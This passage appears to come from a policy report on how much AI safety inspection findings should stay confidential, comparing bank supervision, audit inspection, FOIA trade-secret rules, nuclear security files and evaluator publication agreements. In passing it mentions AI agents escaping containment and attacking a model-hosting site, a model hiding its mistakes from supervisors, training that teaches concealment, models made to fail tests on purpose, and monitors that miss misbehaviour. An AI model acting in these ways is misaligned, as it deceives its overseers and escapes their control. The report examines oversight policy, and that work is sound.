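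Some evidence suggests that the threat of publication matters. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Albert Nagy, 2014) found that smaller audit firms lost market share after the PCAOB published its criticisms of their quality control. *Auditing the Auditors* (Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, 2010) found that companies' choice of auditor did not respond to the PCAOB's ordinary public reports. Those reports omit most of the PCAOB's assessment of a firm's quality control, so clients may have learned too little from them to act.

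Inspection also seems to help when most of its findings stay private. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways that affect this result.

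None of these studies tests what would happen if the PCAOB published everything immediately, but they do suggest that fear of losing customers gives a company a reason to meet a deadline. An AI developer would need a shorter deadline than 12 months, since it could release several models in that time. About 90 days would be more sensible for a fault in monitoring, with extensions for repairs that need longer.

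### The inspection plans that reached KPMG

The PCAOB also has to keep its plans secret from the firms it inspects. It examines only a sample of each firm's audits, and a firm that knows the sample can tidy up those audits and neglect the rest.

KPMG had been doing badly in inspections when it hired a PCAOB employee, Brian Sweet, in 2015. He brought confidential information with him, including which KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. In 2016 and 2017, a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG leaked more inspection plans. KPMG staff used the 2016 list to review audits of several banks again before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017 after a KPMG partner learned of it and reported it. In 2019, the firm paid the SEC a $50 million penalty.

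A jury convicted two of the participants in 2019, but courts later threw out the convictions. A federal appeals court had held in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), a case about leaks from a health agency, that a regulator's confidential plans were not property under the fraud laws. That reasoning also undermines the theory that leaking CSI is theft. If Congress wants to punish people who leak an AI inspector's plans, it should create a specific offence.

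The KPMG case shows that an inspected company can obtain confidential inspection information even when secrecy laws keep it from the public. An AI inspector hoping for a job at a developer would face the same temptation to leak. The inspecting agency could forbid inspectors to join a company they had recently examined. It could also choose which records to sample on the morning of the visit, so that the developer would have much less time to use a leak. Developers would also have to preserve the records in advance, because otherwise they could still alter them after learning which ones had been chosen.

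### Does secrecy make companies frank?

Defenders of bank secrecy argue that banks are franker with officials who will keep their secrets, that officials who hear about problems early can get them corrected early, and that publishing the problems could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. The OCC makes all three arguments in its 2026 proposal, even though it wants to loosen the rules. George (2020), in a speech as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, similarly said that confidentiality helps build trust and makes managers more likely to cooperate.

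Secrecy plausibly makes banks more open with examiners, but the evidence is mostly regulators' own experience, and nobody has tested this by publishing the reports on some banks and not others. Banks also have other reasons to talk, since examiners can question their officers under oath and lying to an examiner is a crime.

AI developers have at least as much reason to be guarded. A manager who admits that staff ignored an alert might see it quoted in a lawsuit, a rival's advertisement or a senator's speech. Yet OpenAI still gave METR and Redwood extensive records and interviews for a report that they then published. OpenAI was under great pressure after the Hugging Face breach, so a developer with no public scandal might have given them less.

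The case for secrecy is strongest for informal conversations, draft findings and individual employees' statements, and weaker for conclusions that an inspector has already checked. A developer may speak freely to an inspector if it knows that she will publish only her final finding, and only after the developer has had a chance to correct factual errors.

### Thirty-one warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

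The case of Silicon Valley Bank counts against the second step of the argument, that frankness leads to early correction. The bank failed on 10 March 2023. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve released its internal review along with more than two dozen confidential documents, including supervisory letters and warnings, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). Fortune (2023) called this a rare look at how the Fed supervises individual banks.

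The documents showed that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. Supervisors had been finding problems since 2020 and had planned to lower one of its ratings, but the bank collapsed first (Blockworks, *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*). The Federal Reserve (2023) mainly blamed the bank's managers and directors for failing to control basic risks.

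A second review, which the Fed commissioned from the consultancy Starling, reported its first findings in September 2026. It found that supervisors knew or should have known about Silicon Valley Bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that supervisors were afraid to act unless they were certain they were right, and that it was unclear who could decide.

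The reviews give different reasons for supervisors' hesitation. The 2023 review, as quoted in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, partly blamed a push to change the Fed's supervisory culture, which led staff to gather more evidence before acting. Starling instead blamed a long-standing fear of mistakes, and cleared both the looser rules that followed a 2018 law and the directives of the Fed's former vice chair for supervision. That conclusion is politically awkward because the current vice chair, Michelle Bowman, commissioned the new review and had supported the looser rules. A second letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), objected that at least three government reviews had already covered the failure. The Fed responds in its *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* that its own staff carried out the first review quickly and with a limited scope.

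Whichever explanation is right, the supervisors had the information they needed and did too little with it. Because the warnings were secret, investors and journalists could not ask why they kept accumulating. An AI inspector could make the same mistake by privately telling a developer every six months that its agents can escape, while the developer keeps promising to fix the problem.

Private warnings therefore need deadlines, and someone outside the inspection team should know when the developer misses one. The Fed now sends its senior officials a monthly report on unresolved concerns. That should help when examiners hesitate, but not when the senior officials themselves are reluctant to act. The PCAOB's threat to publish deals better with that problem, though officials still decide whether the firm has done enough.

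### Would publicity cause a run on an AI developer?

The run on Silicon Valley Bank also supports the final step in the argument, the fear of runs. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and said it needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion or more. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit.

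Fear of a bank run can cause one. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. Its loans and bonds will bring in $105 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only $85 million if it has to sell them this week. If the depositors wait, the bank can pay them all. If they all ask for their money now, it runs out after paying $85 million. Anyone who expects the others to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first, so an alarming report could destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived.

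Silicon Valley Bank was weaker than that example suggests. Its unrealised losses were larger than its capital, so its depositors were reacting to a real weakness. If they had heard about the bank's problems in 2021, before interest rates rose, they might have left more gradually or pushed its managers to fix the problems. But they might also have caused a run two years earlier, so the case doesn't show that publishing the warnings would have saved the bank.

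AI developers have no depositors. If half of a developer's customers cancelled their subscriptions after a bad safety report, the other half would still receive the service they had paid for, so they would have no reason to leave just because others had. A developer that needs to raise money might be more vulnerable, since one investor's refusal can frighten others. But a funding round takes weeks or months, and investors have a good claim to know about serious safety problems before they invest.

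Publishing safety findings could cause two other kinds of rush. Hackers could exploit a security flaw before the developer repaired it, and rivals might speed up their own work if they learned that an unreleased model was unexpectedly capable. The first danger mostly ends when the flaw is repaired, and the second when the model is released. These dangers can justify a delay in publishing, but not the permanent secrecy that banks receive.

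### The case for opening old files

Peter Conti-Brown, who co-wrote a history of American bank supervision, makes a broader case against CSI in Brookings' *The curse of confidential supervisory information*. He argues that consumers don't learn when examiners find that a bank is cheating them, and that investors value banks without knowing how healthy officials think those banks are. Banks cannot publicly challenge supervisors they consider unfair. Historians have been refused records more than a century old, and regulators have deliberately destroyed other records.

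Other critics link this secrecy to poor supervision. Margaret Tahyar, a banking lawyer, told the Senate that the old compromise between secrecy and accountability had become "untenable" and that a rise in leaks was one sign of it (Tahyar (2019)). In Open Banker, three writers who usually disagree about policy argue that supervisors who rarely have to show their work are more prone to capture and complacency. Lawyers for banks have an interest in weakening supervisors, but some people who want tougher supervision make these arguments too.

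Conti-Brown offers three reforms. Regulators could abolish CSI. They could publish parts of it, such as ratings or redacted reports. Or they could preserve everything and publish it after a delay, as the Fed publishes transcripts of its monetary policy meetings after five years. He would prefer a delay of years but would accept decades.

Publishing inspection findings after a delay would suit AI best. Redaction works poorly because there are so few frontier developers. The OCC's proposal would let a bank publish confidential supervisory information (CSI) in an anonymous anecdote that does not reveal anyone's affairs. But if an AI inspector described an unnamed company whose agents had attacked a model-hosting site, readers would know which company it was. A single safety rating would be easy to publish, but inspectors would struggle to defend it because there is no agreed way to measure a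 model's safety.

Publishing records after about five years would let outsiders check inspectors' judgement while many of the people involved were still working in the field. Some records would need to stay secret for longer, including instructions for making weapons and the names of junior staff. Agencies would have to be required to keep the records until publication, or they could delete them to avoid embarrassment.

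### Looser secrecy since 2025

Bank regulators have proposed relaxing some of their confidentiality rules, mostly for the benefit of banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, proposed changes in June 2026, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) followed in August. Both proposals would let banks share confidential supervisory information (CSI) with certain outsiders without asking the regulator first, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) lists affiliates, contractors, candidates for senior jobs and possible merger partners among these outsiders.

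The OCC's version would also cover some trade associations and other nonprofit organisations. Before a merger, a bank could show confidential supervisory information to no more than three possible partners, according to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules For Sharing Confidential Supervisory*. Each partner would have to waive any claim against the OCC over errors in the information. The OCC would delete the reference to criminal penalties from its rule, partly because of recent court decisions. It could still refer leaks to prosecutors, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances.

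Similar permissions would be useful for AI, because a developer might need to show an inspector's findings to an insurer, a cloud provider or a prospective buyer of the company. But if the developer could choose which findings to share, it could show customers a favourable report and keep the next one private. A rule could require a developer that shares a finding to give the recipient every finding on the same subject from the past year.

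Both agencies also propose to open most records after 25 years. The OCC reasons that by then most of the people involved will have left and most of the criticisms will no longer apply. It could still withhold an old record if an exemption applied and there was good cause, for example because the record contained personal information. Opening records after 25 years would help historians of banking, but under the same rule an AI inspector's report from 2027 would stay closed until 2052, long after anyone could use it to correct her agency's mistakes.

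Comments on the two proposals closed on 5 October 2026. The OCC's was still a proposal two weeks later, when Meyerson and Allexon (2026) discussed it in *OCC Plan May Bring Data Sharing Flexibility, Diligence Issues*. The Federal Reserve last updated its own rules in 2020, though Mondaq's *FDIC Moves To Modernize Confidential Information Disclosure Rules* notes that Bowman criticised broad CSI designations in January 2026.

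The PCAOB's secrecy has changed less, although in May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian advised that it did not belong in such a bill. In August 2025, the PCAOB postponed a new quality-control standard by a year, to December 2026. The standard would require audit firms to evaluate their own quality control annually and report the results to the PCAOB on a form that it does not publish.

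## Protection of trade secrets and security-sensitive records

Bank regulators keep nearly everything about an examination secret. Most other inspection laws protect only certain kinds of information, such as a manufacturing process or the layout of a plant's alarms, so someone has to decide which parts of a record qualify. In the log of an escaped agent, for example, one line might reveal how the developer scores its models during training, and another might contain a working password. There is a good case for keeping both secret, but almost none for withholding a line that shows only that staff took ten hours to respond to an alert.

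### Officials who reveal a company's secrets

The general American rule is the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Besides trade secrets, it covers a company's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", which would include most of what an AI inspector reads. A federal official who reveals such information without legal authority faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be dismissed.

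Prosecutors seldom use the Act. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, part of a database of federal prosecutions, lists only two prosecutions under the Act for fiscal year 2026. A company cannot sue under the Act, but since *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a court to stop an agency from unlawfully releasing its information.

The Act also does not cover an IVO's employees. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant was an officer or employee of the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. The statute adds only a few others, such as private-sector staff on assignment to an agency. An IVO employee who sold a developer's training code might still be guilty of stealing trade secrets, a separate crime, but one who carelessly described the code to a friend at a rival company would probably have broken only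 a contract.

Drug inspections have a better rule in this respect. Section 331(j) of title 21 forbids "any person" to reveal a trade-secret method or process that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned through its inspections, or to use it for their own advantage. An inspector therefore breaks the law if she uses what she learned to start a competing business, even if she tells nobody. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, and a repeat offence up to three.

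The drug rule protects less information than the Trade Secrets Act because it covers only methods and processes. Under the rule, the FDA can still publish an inspector's list of faults at a factory with the details of the process blacked out, and it posts some of these lists online. An AI law could bind as wide a range of people as the drug rule does, including IVOs and outside experts, and add a similar ban on private use of the information.

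### What the public can obtain

Once an inspector takes a copy of a record, anyone may request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Banks' records have their own exemption, but an AI developer would mostly rely on Exemption 4. It protects trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government.

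Courts read "trade secret" narrowly under this exemption. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, the secret must relate directly to how a product is made. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets, because they concern the finished product. By the same reasoning, the term would cover a recipe for training a model but not how often the model's answers are deceptive.

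Companies can still try to protect the lying rate as confidential commercial information. For 45 years this was fairly hard, because a company required to give the government information usually had to show that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), by six votes to three according to SCOTUSblog. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary.

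The new test suits AI developers, who keep most of their records private. But it also gives an agency some control. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* says that information loses its confidential character if the agency told the company beforehand that it would publish the information. If an AI agency announced in advance that it would publish the result of every failed safety test, developers could not later call those results confidential.

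The announcement would have to be specific. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a passengers' group asked for the documents behind the government's decision to let the aircraft fly again. In 2023, a federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold them, although the agency's officials had publicly promised transparency. The technical basis for declaring the aircraft safe therefore stayed largely secret.

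Whether Exemption 4 applies also depends on who produced the information. In 1969, a court held that the exemption did not cover the government's own tests of hearing aids, because officials had obtained only the hearing aids from outside. In 2004, another court applied it to inspectors' observations of the weight, colour and sugar content of raisins at a company's plant. If CAISI tested a model on its own computers, the results would be more like the hearing-aid tests, while an inspector's notes on a developer's logs would be more like the raisin observations.

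Information is not commercial merely because its disclosure would embarrass a company. Courts have disagreed about whether information about a company's efforts to obey the law is commercial. A court in Washington treated a description of a compliance programme as commercial. In 2021, a court in New York refused to treat information about Volkswagen's programme that way, because the government had not shown how it was connected to the company's sales or profits. A court could therefore find that a developer's procedure for handling alerts is commercial, or that it is not.

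Since 2016, an agency has also had to foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record. The Department of Justice notes that some courts look for harm to the company's business, while one court in California considered the loss of privacy enough.

Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act requires it to withhold whatever the Act covers, unless another law authorises disclosure. For years, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. *Argus Leader* then broadened the exemption, leaving it uncertain whether the Act still covers everything in it. Congress could avoid the problem by listing in an AI law the findings that officials may publish.

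### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) plan to publish health and safety data on the company's pesticides and use the data to evaluate competitors' products.

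The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had said when Monsanto handed over each piece of data:

- Before October 1972, the law promised nothing specific about secrecy, so disclosure would not be a taking. The Trade Secrets Act was not such a promise.
- From then until September 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed secrecy for data that a company had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data could be a taking.
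- After September 1978, a new law allowed disclosure. Monsanto knew this when it applied to sell its products, so it could not complain.

A government that has promised to keep a developer's secret may still be able to publish it and then compensate the developer. Suppose Congress promised in 2027 never to disclose developers' training methods and repealed the promise in 2030. If the government then published a method it had received in 2028, it might have to compensate the developer, but probably not if it had received the method in 2031.

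Warning companies in advance that their secrets could be disclosed may not always be enough to avoid a taking. A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to submit the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking, even though the companies knew the terms. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court distinguished permission to sell dangerous pesticides from the ordinary right to sell produce, which the government cannot treat as a special favour. A developer would argue that selling a chatbot is more like selling raisins, but the government would have a better argument if the model could help make a weapon.

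The pesticide law also shows how to separate safety information from trade secrets. Test results on a registered pesticide are public, but manufacturing processes and some ingredient details are not. The EPA can disclose even those when necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. A similar rule for AI would make test results public by default and training methods public only in an emergency.

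### Security files

Trade-secret protection depends on whether information is valuable to competitors. A list of weak passwords has little value to an honest competitor but would be very useful to a thief, so governments have created separate categories for security files.

| Category | What it covers | Who may see it | Penalty for a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | How nuclear plants and materials are guarded | People who need it for their work and have passed background checks | Civil penalties; up to two years in prison if wilful, or 20 if meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country |
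| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | Chemical plants' weaknesses and security plans | Trained people who need it | Civil penalties; discipline for federal staff |
| Protected Critical Infrastructure Information | Security information that owners of critical infrastructure volunteer | Trained people who need it to protect infrastructure | For federal employees, up to a year in prison and loss of their job |
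| Classified information | Information under government control whose release would damage national security | People with a clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a need to know | Usually up to ten years in prison for defence information |

None of these categories clearly covers what an AI inspector would collect. The first two apply to other industries, and the legal authority behind the chemical category has lapsed along with the inspection programme. The third might cover details that a developer volunteers about its defences, since information technology counts as critical infrastructure, but not details the law requires it to hand over.

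Officials could classify some inspection files, but this would often be awkward. Many AI researchers are foreign nationals, who generally cannot get an American clearance. If officials classified their report on a developer's network, some of the engineers who had to repair the network could not read it. The engineers could still use the developer's own records, because officials cannot ordinarily classify information that the government neither owns nor controls. Nuclear weapons designs are an exception, because American law treats them as secret from the moment someone creates them. This would matter if a model produced one in a test.

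Safeguards Information is the best model for AI. It is unclassified, so a plant's ordinary staff can use it after a background check, and its rules bind private companies as well as officials. The statute also requires the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed. Since 2006, the NRC has published the cover letters of its security inspection reports, which show the public whether inspectors found a problem but not how to exploit it.

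### Secrecy duties in Europe and under treaties

Article 78(1) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as inspections and investigations, national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The duty clearly covers outside experts, unlike the American Trade Secrets Act.

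The paragraph refers to an exception in the EU's trade-secrets directive, which protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest and journalists exercising their freedom of expression. The paragraph sets no penalty for leaks, but officials face discipline under their staff rules, and a company can sue the EU for its losses.

Informants can also sue an authority that exposes them. Stanley Adams, who worked for the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly gave the European Commission evidence that the company had broken competition law. The Commission then gave Roche documents that allowed the company to identify him, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In 1985, the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of his losses. An AI inspector who shows a developer her evidence could expose an engineer who provided it, even without naming anyone.

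EU bodies must presume that the public interest in disclosure outweighs a company's commercial interests when the information concerns emissions into the environment. In 2019, the EU's General Court relied on this rule to overturn the European Food Safety Authority's refusal to release studies on whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. The AI Act has no such presumption for studies of whether a model is dangerous.

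International inspectors have to satisfy governments as well as companies. Managed access protects secrets during an inspection, and other rules govern the information inspectors take away. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreements bar it from passing on what it learns, except to its board and staff, who may receive what they need. If a country considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must be willing to examine the drawings in that country, provided that the drawings remain available there for further examination.

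The IAEA can discipline an employee who leaks, but it has no criminal court, so only a government can prosecute. Journalists still often obtain the agency's confidential reports on Iran soon after member governments receive them. Secrecy does not prevent the board from telling the UN Security Council that a country has broken its agreement, because the agency can report a violation without publishing the plant's plans.

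The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors must ask only for the information they need, and the OPCW, which employs them, grades its confidential documents at three levels. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A special commission can settle disputes over breaches, but the OPCW is not liable when its staff leak confidential information.

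In 1998, Congress partly filled that gap for American companies by letting them claim compensation from the US government if an OPCW inspector's actions amount to taking their property. After *Monsanto*, disclosing a trade secret presumably counts as such a taking. A developer might accept an outside examiner more readily if it knew the government would compensate it for the examiner's mistakes.

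### Exemptions in the AI laws

California's SB 53 exempts three kinds of document from the state's public-records law: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' summaries of risks from internal use, and employees' reports of danger. Each exemption covers the whole document, so the public has no right to even the harmless parts of an incident report, such as its date. From 2027, the state must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming companies.

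The FRONTIER Act would do much the same for independent assessments. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that reach the under secretary are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. This exemption resembles bank secrecy more than Exemption 4, but the developer must itself publish a redacted version of each assessment report. It may redact only what is reasonably necessary to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and personal privacy.

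The bill's exemption does not cover what developers send directly to the government, including incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use and unredacted copies of their published documents. To be withheld, these records would need another exemption, most likely Exemption 4. The bill describes the incident reports and risk summaries as confidential and limits access to officials with a specific need to know, which a court would probably accept as an assurance of privacy. It gives no similar assurance for the unredacted documents.

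The exemption also mentions only materials disclosed to the under secretary. The attorney general could ask for the same assessment report, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive it. Commerce could refuse a newspaper's request for the report under the new exemption, but the Justice Department would have to find another reason to refuse, and a state would apply its own records law.

The bill requires Commerce to write rules for IVOs that include a secure way to submit reports and a process for "securely processing sensitive information and protecting trade secrets". It does not define sensitive information or make leaking it a crime. Commerce could define the term and require officials to mark individual passages rather than whole reports. It could also make a leak grounds for revoking an IVO's licence, but only Congress could make leaking a crime.

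### Three records from one developer

An inspector's file on a developer might contain a description of a training method that made a model deceptive, a list of 12 unrepaired security flaws, and a safety test result showing that the model hid its mistakes from its supervisors in 8% of trials. All three are relevant to risk, but they are secret for different reasons.

The training method is the hardest case. It might be a way of scoring answers that makes a model much better at programming but also teaches it to conceal errors. Because the developer uses it to make its product, it is a trade secret even under the narrow definition. But it is also the cause of the danger, and other developers, who may be about to adopt something similar, can't avoid the mistake without knowing what it was.

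Officials could publish a general warning, for example that models learn to hide errors when the grader checks only their final answers. This may be enough for an experienced team, but a warning precise enough to help every developer may also reveal the useful part of the method to competitors. An exception for unreasonable risk, like the one in the pesticide law, would suit this situation. After hearing from the developer, an agency could disclose the method if a general warning had failed or would obviously fail. Congress could agree to pay the developer what the method was worth.

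The security flaws need the strictest secrecy, but only for a while. They would fit a category like Safeguards Information. They are not trade secrets in the narrow sense, since nobody uses an unrepaired flaw to make a model. An agency can tell customers that there are 12 serious flaws and that the developer has missed its deadline for repairing them, without revealing where they are. Even the number could attract attackers, so the agency might reasonably wait a few weeks before publishing it. Once the developer has repaired the flaws, most of the list should be public.

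The case for secrecy is weakest for a failed test result. The 8% figure describes how the finished model behaves, just as the airbag data described how airbags performed. Exemption 4 would probably not apply if the government ran the test. A developer that ran the test itself could call the result confidential, but many developers publish other test results when they release a model. A developer that publishes its good results will find it harder to persuade a court that it customarily keeps such results private, though it could reply that it has always chosen which ones to release.

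Some parts of the test should stay secret, because developers could train their models to pass published questions and a transcript might contain instructions for an attack. The agency could still publish what it tested, how many trials it ran and how often the model failed. American law already requires an agency that withholds part of a record to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the withheld part.

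As these three records show, trade secret status is a poor guide to what the public needs to know. Officials can usually disclose a test result without the questions, and the number of flaws without their locations. But the training method may be both the trade secret and the source of the danger, so lawmakers have to decide which interest prevails or provide for compensation.

### The unpublished framework for covered models

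An agency can also keep its own rules secret. The federal framework for testing covered frontier models, for example, is still unpublished. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, officials discussed the framework at the White House on 4 August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and the companies agreed to it.

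Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from unnamed sources. A covered model is reportedly one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents a national security risk. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be excluded. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risk. A participating developer would submit a nearly finished model. The government would hold it in a high-security environment and keep detailed records of access, and the developer's employees would have limited access to it.

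The June order allows the government to classify the process for deciding whether a model is covered, and there are good reasons to keep some of it secret. The cyber tests may contain real attack techniques, and a test that shows which weaknesses the NSA looks for could help a foreign government. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train a model to fail them on purpose and avoid being covered.

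These reasons do not apply to the definition of a covered model, the choice of trusted partners or the terms on which officials handle a developer's information. A small company that has not seen the definition cannot tell whether it should submit a model, and researchers cannot judge whether the promised security is adequate without seeing the terms. Smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval, which would favour the companies that took part in the discussions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

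Officials have long classified too much. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he read for it should not have been classified. Officials may lose their careers for wrongly releasing a secret but rarely suffer for withholding a harmless document. Classification rules forbid them to classify documents to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders have trouble enforcing that ban when they cannot see the document.

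Nobody has shown that this happened here, and it is not clear whether the framework is classified or just unpublished. The difference would matter if someone requested the framework, because the government could withhold properly classified passages under another exemption, but Exemption 4 would probably not protect the rest. The Department of Justice's guide cites a 2016 decision that contract terms were not "obtained from a person" because the government had negotiated and agreed to them. The same reasoning should apply to a framework that officials wrote themselves, though not to any company secrets in it.

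The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles a similar problem by publishing only part of its rules. Its regulations describe in general terms the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to defend against, including that they may have inside help and may use vehicle bombs, but the details of their numbers and weapons stay secret. The White House could likewise publish the framework's definitions, deadlines and rules on handling information, and keep the test questions and exact thresholds in a classified annex.

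## Who else may see or use the information

A confidentiality rule restricts who may know what is in an inspector's file, and a use limit restricts what those people may do with the information. Suppose an inspector lawfully sends the log of the escaped agent to a colleague at the Pentagon, who tells nobody but cancels the developer's contract because of it. The colleague has not broken confidentiality, so only a use limit would have prevented the cancellation.

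Public information can also have limits on its use. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes its reports on plane crashes, but people who sue over a crash may not use the board's conclusions as evidence.

### What embedded assessors may publish

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". In October, however, two unnamed people told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. As late as 5 October, the companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved beyond that position.

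Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it said it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

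These replies leave the companies a good deal of control. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, Anthropic can approve the programme's first report, although Amodei presented the programme as free from such control. OpenAI's answer depends on what counts as confidential. A person who knew of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what readers need to judge a model's risk.

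OpenAI seems to have loosened its terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said that evaluators needed its approval to publish results of pre-release tests, and that it had the final say on what went into its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models.

Apollo Research's November 2026 agreement with OpenAI gives the assessor more freedom. Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how removals affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

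The table compares these terms with two statutory schemes.

| Rule | What the developer may have removed | What readers learn about the gap | Who can overrule the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's agreement | Confidential information, including evidence | How the redaction affects Apollo's conclusions | Nobody, in the terms Mowshowitz quotes |
| California's SB 53, for developers' own documents | What it must remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows | A court, if the state's attorney general sues |
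| FRONTIER Act (bill), for IVO reports | What is reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, safety, privacy or "risk-prevention mechanisms" | The nature of each redaction and the reason for it | The under secretary for AI security |

Apollo's terms are better for readers in one respect, because Apollo can explain how a removed passage affects its argument. But under the FRONTIER Act, officials can always see the unredacted report, whereas if OpenAI removes evidence from Apollo's report, perhaps nobody outside the two organisations will ever check that evidence.

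The bill's protection for "risk-prevention mechanisms" is worrying because a developer's monitor is such a mechanism. If an IVO found that the monitor missed five out of six cases of misbehaviour, the developer might black out the figure. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, federal officials and participating state attorneys general can ask the under secretary to review a redaction, but the IVO and the public can't. The under secretary has 30 days to decide. The bill provides no such review for the annual audit reports, though the developer may redact them only for purposes the bill lists, such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, and must justify what it removes.

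The attestation rule for what employees tell Apollo gives OpenAI some control over a whole kind of evidence, and neither statute has anything like it. According to Mowshowitz, Transluce accepted an outright ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

An assessor may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face breach. But they changed the report's emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. They also told readers that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and this worry shaped some of their decisions about what to write and redact. An IVO with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry, though the developer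 would still choose which IVO to hire.

### Different reports for different readers

One way to reduce these disputes is to stop treating publication as a single decision. Kalkar and colleagues propose five levels of disclosure:

- **Full report:** The developer and the body that licenses evaluators receive everything. A regulator or court also does if the developer has to correct something.
- **Case extracts:** People who settle a dispute receive only the parts that concern it.
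- **Findings for users of the model:** A business that uses the model learns what affects its own system, but not the developer's secrets.
- **Aggregate findings:** Standards bodies and policymakers receive anonymous results from many evaluations.
- **Public statement:** Everyone learns what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

The full report on the escaped agent would include the log. A bank that uses the same model might learn which settings make an escape more likely, and the public would learn that the developer's containment had failed.

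Under the proposal, a neutral authority would make binding decisions on access, and a panel of other IVOs would examine disputed findings. The record would show any remaining disagreement. This is better than letting the developer decide, but the panel's members might hope to work for the same developer later. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying the panel from a common fund, which should help.

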